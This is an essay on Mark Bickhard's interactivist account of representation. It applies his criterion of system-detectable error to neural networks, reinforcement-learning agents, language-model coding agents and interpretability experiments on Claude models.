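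Bickhard is harder on the theory of autopoiesis, although it starts from the same connection between life and cognition as his own theory. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term for a system that continuously produces the components it is made of, as a cell does. Bickhard objects in the 2016 article that the definition covers only what happens inside the system. It leaves out the environment and the need to stay far from equilibrium, so it can't be used to describe how an organism knows its surroundings. It also leaves no room for learning, because a system either produces itself or does not. Ezequiel Di Paolo later added "adaptivity", an organism's capacity to regulate itself by degrees, which Bickhard considers ad hoc and in conflict with the original definition.

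Enactivism, a broader movement that grew out of autopoiesis, describes living things as "sense-making". Bickhard suspects that an observer supplies the sense, much as he thinks an observer supplies the content of a trained network's patterns. Enactivists trace the norms of living things to their being "precarious", which he says is a normative label without an explanation. But Hanne De Jaegher and Di Paolo do explain the term in a passage he quotes, where they say that the component processes would run down if isolated from the network that sustains them. This is very close to Bickhard's own description of a flame. If it does not yield a norm for the enactivists, he needs to explain why self-maintenance does.

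### Beer's agents and the case against representation

The 1998 paper includes the cognitive scientist Randall Beer among those who argued that representation is not a useful notion. Beer studies simple simulated agents in great detail. In one well-known series of experiments, an agent moves from side to side to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. An evolutionary algorithm sets the weights of its small network. Successful agents centre themselves under the object and sweep back and forth before staying or moving away. Beer explains this choice by the joint dynamics of agent and object during the sweep, without identifying an internal state that means "circle".

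Bickhard's general response is that a system may have interactive representation that its designers have not recognised. This seems doubtful for Beer's agent. It differentiates circles from diamonds by interacting with them, but it does not have to register that a catch has failed, because the trial ends when the object lands. By Bickhard's own standard, Beer has good reason to leave representation out of his explanation of the agent.

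Animals that learn from a miss are a harder case, but a dynamicist can reply that a missed fly changes some variables in the frog's nervous system, and that these changes alter its next attempt. On this view, equations that cover these changes leave nothing for representation to explain. Bickhard can answer that some differences in organisation are easy to miss in the equations. Two frogs might flick at the same flies in the same way, one because of a trigger and the other because of an indicated outcome, and only the second could use a miss as an error. A dynamicist can accept this difference and still decline to call it representation. The two sides would then still disagree about whether the second frog was *wrong* about the fly or merely in a state that leads to different behaviour next time.

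Others take a middle position. *Explanation, Representation and the Dynamical Hypothesis* (2001) treats talk of representation as indispensable in psychology but does not locate representations in the brain. *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind* rejects van Gelder's programme as an alternative to computation and connectionism but keeps dynamical mathematics as a tool. Another worry is that defenders of representation will stretch the notion to fit anything. Schvaneveldt and Van Orden's *Dynamics or Representational Epicycles?* reviews a collection, including a chapter by Bickhard, that set out to defend the representational theory of mind against dynamical and situated critics. The title alludes to the extra circles astronomers once added to preserve the theory that the planets move around the Earth. The worry applies less to Bickhard than to someone defending encodings, because his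 account rules out most of what cognitive scientists have called representations.

Beer has moved away from any single dynamical doctrine. In his recent essay *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, he writes that the mathematical idea of a dynamical system is too weak on its own to be a scientific theory of anything. His proposed framework also draws on embodiment, enaction, neuroscience and "biogenic" approaches, which start from the biology of living things. Beer and Bickhard therefore agree that dynamics needs supplementing, and they turn to some of the same sources. But an explanation that draws on these sources needs a notion of truth only if some of the behaviour it covers depends on whether the animal gets things right or wrong. Bickhard's best candidate for such behaviour is learning from error.

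## Judging whether a learned network represents anything

Bickhard also bases his test for representation on learning from error. Many philosophers say that a representation must be capable of being wrong. In *Interaction and Representation*, Bickhard adds that the system itself, not just an observer, must be able to detect the error and use it. He calls this system-detectable error.

Bickhard argues that if a state's being false could never make a difference to a system, the state cannot be true for that system either, and any truth it has exists only for whoever is studying the system. He also argues that a system that cannot register its mistakes has no basis for correcting its actions or for learning. He sums this up in *Robots and Representations*: "Only anticipations can be falsified; therefore only anticipations can be learned."

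Suppose a frog flicks its tongue at a pebble. On Millikan's account, the frog's inner state is in error because evolution gave it the function of indicating flies, and there is no fly. Bickhard points out that the frog cannot detect this error by comparing its state with its species' history. It would also need an independent way to tell that the object is a pebble, which would make the comparison unnecessary. On his own account, the frog only has to register whether the internal state it indicated, such as the one that normally follows swallowing, occurs. A robot's program could do the same with two pointers, neither of which has to represent anything. One points to the routine that carries out the action, and the other points to a memory location that should contain a "1" afterwards.

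The check shows that some condition for success was missing but not which one, so the frog can't tell a pebble from a fly that got away. Bickhard requires only that the system could detect the error. For example, someone who misremembers a phone number and never dials it won't find out that they were wrong.

### Whose error training reduces

Supervised training might seem to pass this test easily, since it consists of correcting errors. The training program expresses the difference between the network's output y and a target t as a loss, such as L = (y − t)², and adjusts each weight w to lower it:

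w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. The network produces y, but the trainer supplies t, and the training program computes the difference. No activation in the network registers that difference, and after training the program stops computing it.

One could count the network and the training program as a single system. Bickhard's 1993 article offers some support for this, because it describes a minimal learner as a system with a second process that tries out new forms of organisation when the system's actions fail and stays mostly idle when they succeed. A training program does something similar, but the only error it detects is disagreement with the target. If someone has labelled a photograph of a cat "dog", a network that answers "cat" gets a high loss, and the program adjusts the weights to make "dog" more likely. Nothing in the combined system distinguishes this case from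 a real mistake, so the trainer still sets the standard of correctness.

Language models are a less clear case. They learn mostly by predicting the next word of existing text, and each prediction can be checked against the actual next word. But the text stays the same whatever the model predicts, so the model is not interacting with anything. When it later generates text, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, and there is no independent next word to check it against.

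In *Interaction and Representation*, Bickhard says that any learning without system-detectable error is "pre-formed or pre-designed". This seems too strong, since nobody designed NETtalk's vowel pattern. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that a network that can't detect its own errors depends on someone else to correct it and stops improving when the corrections stop.

### Four kinds of system

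Bickhard does not appear to have published a detailed assessment of deep learning or language models. The show notes for Brain Inspired's *BI 109 Mark Bickhard* (2021), a podcast interview with about ten minutes on AI, mention his view that the encoding account of representation hinders the field, but the wording is the host's. Bickhard (2025), in *The Whole Person*, includes a section on AI and cognitive science among his analyses of rival accounts of representation. Any verdict on particular current systems is therefore an application of his criteria and not his own judgement. The criteria amount to four questions:

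1. Do the system's internal states select what it does next in its surroundings?
2. Does the system indicate, before it acts, an internal outcome that the action should produce?
3. Can it register that this outcome did not occur, and does that change what it does?
4. Is the goal that the action serves the system's own?

A fixed image classifier does badly on all of them. It receives a photograph, produces two numbers and stops. An engineer could connect it to a cat flap that unlocks when the first number is high, and its states would then select an action. But the photograph would only trigger the unlocking, and if a raccoon came in, the device would not detect the mistake. Bickhard, in *Information and Representation in Autonomous Agents*, says that such triggering is good enough where the world is reliable or mistakes do little harm, which is why simple organisms can manage with it.

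During supervised training, the same classifier changes in response to error, but it still takes no action whose result it could anticipate. The training program corrects it, and the trainer sets the goal.

Reinforcement learning comes much closer to what Bickhard describes. An agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called a reward. In one common method, Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in situation s. It usually chooses the action with the highest estimate. It then receives a reward r, arrives in a new situation s′, and computes

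δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here the maximum is over the actions a′ available next, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. When δ is not zero, the agent moves its estimate towards the result. It has therefore chosen an action by its anticipated outcome, registered a discrepancy and adjusted. All the quantities it compares are internal, as Bickhard requires. In a game with dice, a single discrepancy may be bad luck, so only a run of them shows that an estimate was false.

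This ability may disappear when developers switch learning off. The agent then keeps choosing by its estimates without checking them. Other reinforcement-learning agents learn to link situations directly to actions and make no estimate when they act, so they resemble the bacterium that swims when sugar triggers it.

A language-model agent might edit a program, run a test, read that the test failed, and edit the program again. Its weights stay fixed, but the failure message becomes part of its input and changes its next step. In *Robots and Representations*, Bickhard argued that connectionist architectures could not have interactive representation because their outputs did not affect their later inputs through the environment. This agent's outputs do, so his reason does not apply to it, even though its core is a neural network.

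It is harder to tell whether the agent anticipates anything, because the word "failed" might simply trigger another edit. Programmers often write a test for a feature before the feature exists and run it expecting it to fail. If it passes, something is probably wrong with the test. Faced with such a pass, an agent that merely responds to "failed" would take it as success and move on, whereas an agent that had anticipated a failure would treat it as an error and investigate. An experimenter could lead an agent to expect either a pass or a failure, present the same result in both cases, and compare what it does next. Bickhard should not object if the expectation is in a plan the agent has written out, provided that the plan affects its behaviour.

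### Reading and altering a model's states

Researchers can also look for representations inside a network by decoding. They record the network's activations for many inputs and train a second, simpler model to predict some property of the input from those activations. If the decoder can tell whether a sentence is in the past tense, the activations carry information about tense, but the network may not use it. Similarly, a doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, but the bones do not represent age. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) makes this point in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. A system can have high mutual information with something in its environment without having any state that functions as a representation of it. Decoding thus establishes a correspondence, much like the one found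 between NETtalk's patterns and vowels.

An intervention can show whether the network uses the information. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Haiku this way in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They trained a second network to split the model's activations into features, each active mainly for some recognisable topic. When the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features related to Texas became active and the model output "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features related to California, the output changed to "Sacramento". In rhyming couplets, features for a possible rhyme became active before the model began the second line. When the researchers replaced these with features for a different rhyme word in 25 poems, the line ended with the new word 70% of the time.

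In the 1991 paper, Bickhard says that a representation could only select the further activity of the system it is in. The interventions show that the Texas and rhyme features do this, which decoding could not have shown. But he adds that a representation must also be able to be wrong from the system's own perspective. The researchers could tell that "Sacramento" was the wrong answer to the original question, but the experiment gives no evidence that the model could detect the error.

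The planned rhyme is a better candidate, because it concerns a word the model has yet to write, and the line may end differently. In a related experiment, reported in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey made it look as if a model had replied with an out-of-place word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also inserted activity associated with "bread" into the model's earlier activations, the model tended to accept the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended partly on its own earlier states and not just on whether the word suited the conversation.

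This is some evidence that a model can compare what it produced with what it was going to produce, but the ability is unreliable. In another experiment in the same study, models had to notice and name a concept that Lindsey had inserted, and Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best at it, succeeded about 20% of the time. In the stray-word experiment, the model also judged the word only because Lindsey asked about it. Bickhard would care more about whether a mismatch led the model to correct itself without being asked.

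### Resemblance to the world

A defender of networks can reply that Bickhard is wrong to require that a system be able to detect its own errors. A traveller can rely on a map because distances on it match distances on the ground, and if they didn't match, the map would be inaccurate even if the traveller never noticed. Perhaps a network's states likewise represent the world because their structure matches the world's and the network's success depends on that match.

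The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack argues in *The Physics of Representation* (2021) that any system that behaves intelligently must have states like this. An image of 300 black or white pixels can take 2³⁰⁰ forms, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no system could learn a separate response to each. Networks can recognise new photographs because, like brains, they have built-in tendencies that suit the structure of the physical world. Poldrack concludes that both brains and networks have representations in the philosophers' sense.

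In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. They decoded the positions of the discs from the network's activations. When they altered the activations to flip a disc, its predictions largely matched the altered board.

More recent defenders apply similar reasoning to language models. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that these models meet key conditions of several philosophical theories of representation, including structural theories and theories that appeal to function. *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets a stricter standard than much of machine learning, where almost any state between input and output counts as a representation. But it does not require a system to have introspective access to its representations, because standard examples in cognitive science,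 such as cognitive maps and feature detectors, are unconscious.

In the 1993 article, Bickhard argues that replacing symbolic correspondences with what he calls "analogical" ones makes no difference, because the system still knows nothing about the correspondence. This seems right as an objection to the idea that resemblance alone is enough for representation. For example, the widths of a tree's rings mirror past rainfall, but the tree does nothing with the resemblance.

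The reply is much weaker against resemblance that a system uses. A rat does not have to know that its internal map resembles a maze. If the map leads it to expect food around a corner and there is none, the rat can find out that the map was wrong. Bickhard would say that the content lies in the expectation, and that the resemblance explains why such expectations usually come true. He and the defender of resemblance then agree that the rat represents something, but disagree about whether the content is the layout of the maze or what will happen if the rat turns left. They disagree more sharply about the Othello network, which uses its board-like states to make predictions but, after training, receives no sign that a predicted move was illegal. A defender of resemblance can say that the altered network misrepresents the board, while Bickhard holds that only the researchers can say so.

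### Whether a machine's goal can be its own

Bickhard allows that machines can represent. In the 1991 paper, he says that interactive representation rests on principles that are "in-principle easy to design and to build", although interesting cases would be complex. A designer can install the kind of internal switch that Bickhard counts as a goal. *The Emergence of Representation in Autonomous Embodied Agents* adds that natural and artificial agents face the same problem of what to do next, and that the obvious solution is a form of representation.

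If a goal-directed design is enough, some current systems probably have minimal representations. A Q-learning agent would have them while it learns, and a coding agent would have them if it checks results against outcomes it has indicated. These agents would represent very little, for example that a move will bring a certain amount of reward or that an edit will make a test pass.

His account of function sets a higher standard, because it ties function to self-maintenance. The 1993 article already explains function this way, and *Robots and Representations*, which says that moderately complex robots represent things for themselves, came afterwards, so the higher standard was not simply a later change of mind. In *Interaction and Representation*, Bickhard presents self-maintenance as one way to explain function and allows that another might work, but he rules out explanations that rely on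 a system's history or an observer's judgement. A designer's intentions would not help either, because any error would then be the designer's. It is hard to see what else could give a robot's internal tests their function. His recent book ties function to self-maintenance more closely, describing indications of interactions as appropriate for "this particular recursively self-maintenant system" (quoted in Lundh, 2025, *Book review*).

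Critics of AI often object that its goals come from outside. *Self-Concern Across Scales* (Sims, 2022) says that designers give agents tasks that have no relevance to the agents. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) denies that language models are autonomous agents, partly because the models do not generate their own goals. Bickhard cannot base this objection on where a goal came from, because he holds that a system's origins do not determine its functions. A lion that came into existence by accident would be just as hungry as the one in the zoo. On his account, the goal is the lion's own because the lion will die if it does not eat.

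Current language models have nothing comparable at stake. Stored weights last without doing anything, much as an atom does. A running model needs electricity, but its operators supply that whether or not any particular test passes. A defender could appeal to the 1993 article, where Bickhard counts a consequence as functional if it makes a pattern more likely to persist or recur. Companies keep and copy models that write good code, so writing good code might count as functional. Bickhard says that the functions of tools depend on their users' intentions, which he cannot use to explain representation without circularity. Yet a dog's begging also works through people's intentions, and it still helps keep the dog alive. A better reply would be that an unwanted dog still needs food, whereas unwanted weights stay as they are until someone deletes them.

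Bishop and Nasuto draw a stricter conclusion from the same idea. They argue that the molecular processes in a single cell are the learning itself, not just a description of it, so a computation that only modelled them would lack what matters. Bickhard's definition of function does not by itself require living cells. A robot vacuum that returns to its dock when its battery runs low helps keep its own processes going, so it can more plausibly be said to have its own goal than a language model can. It also represents something if it anticipates the result of docking, but not if the low battery simply triggers its return.
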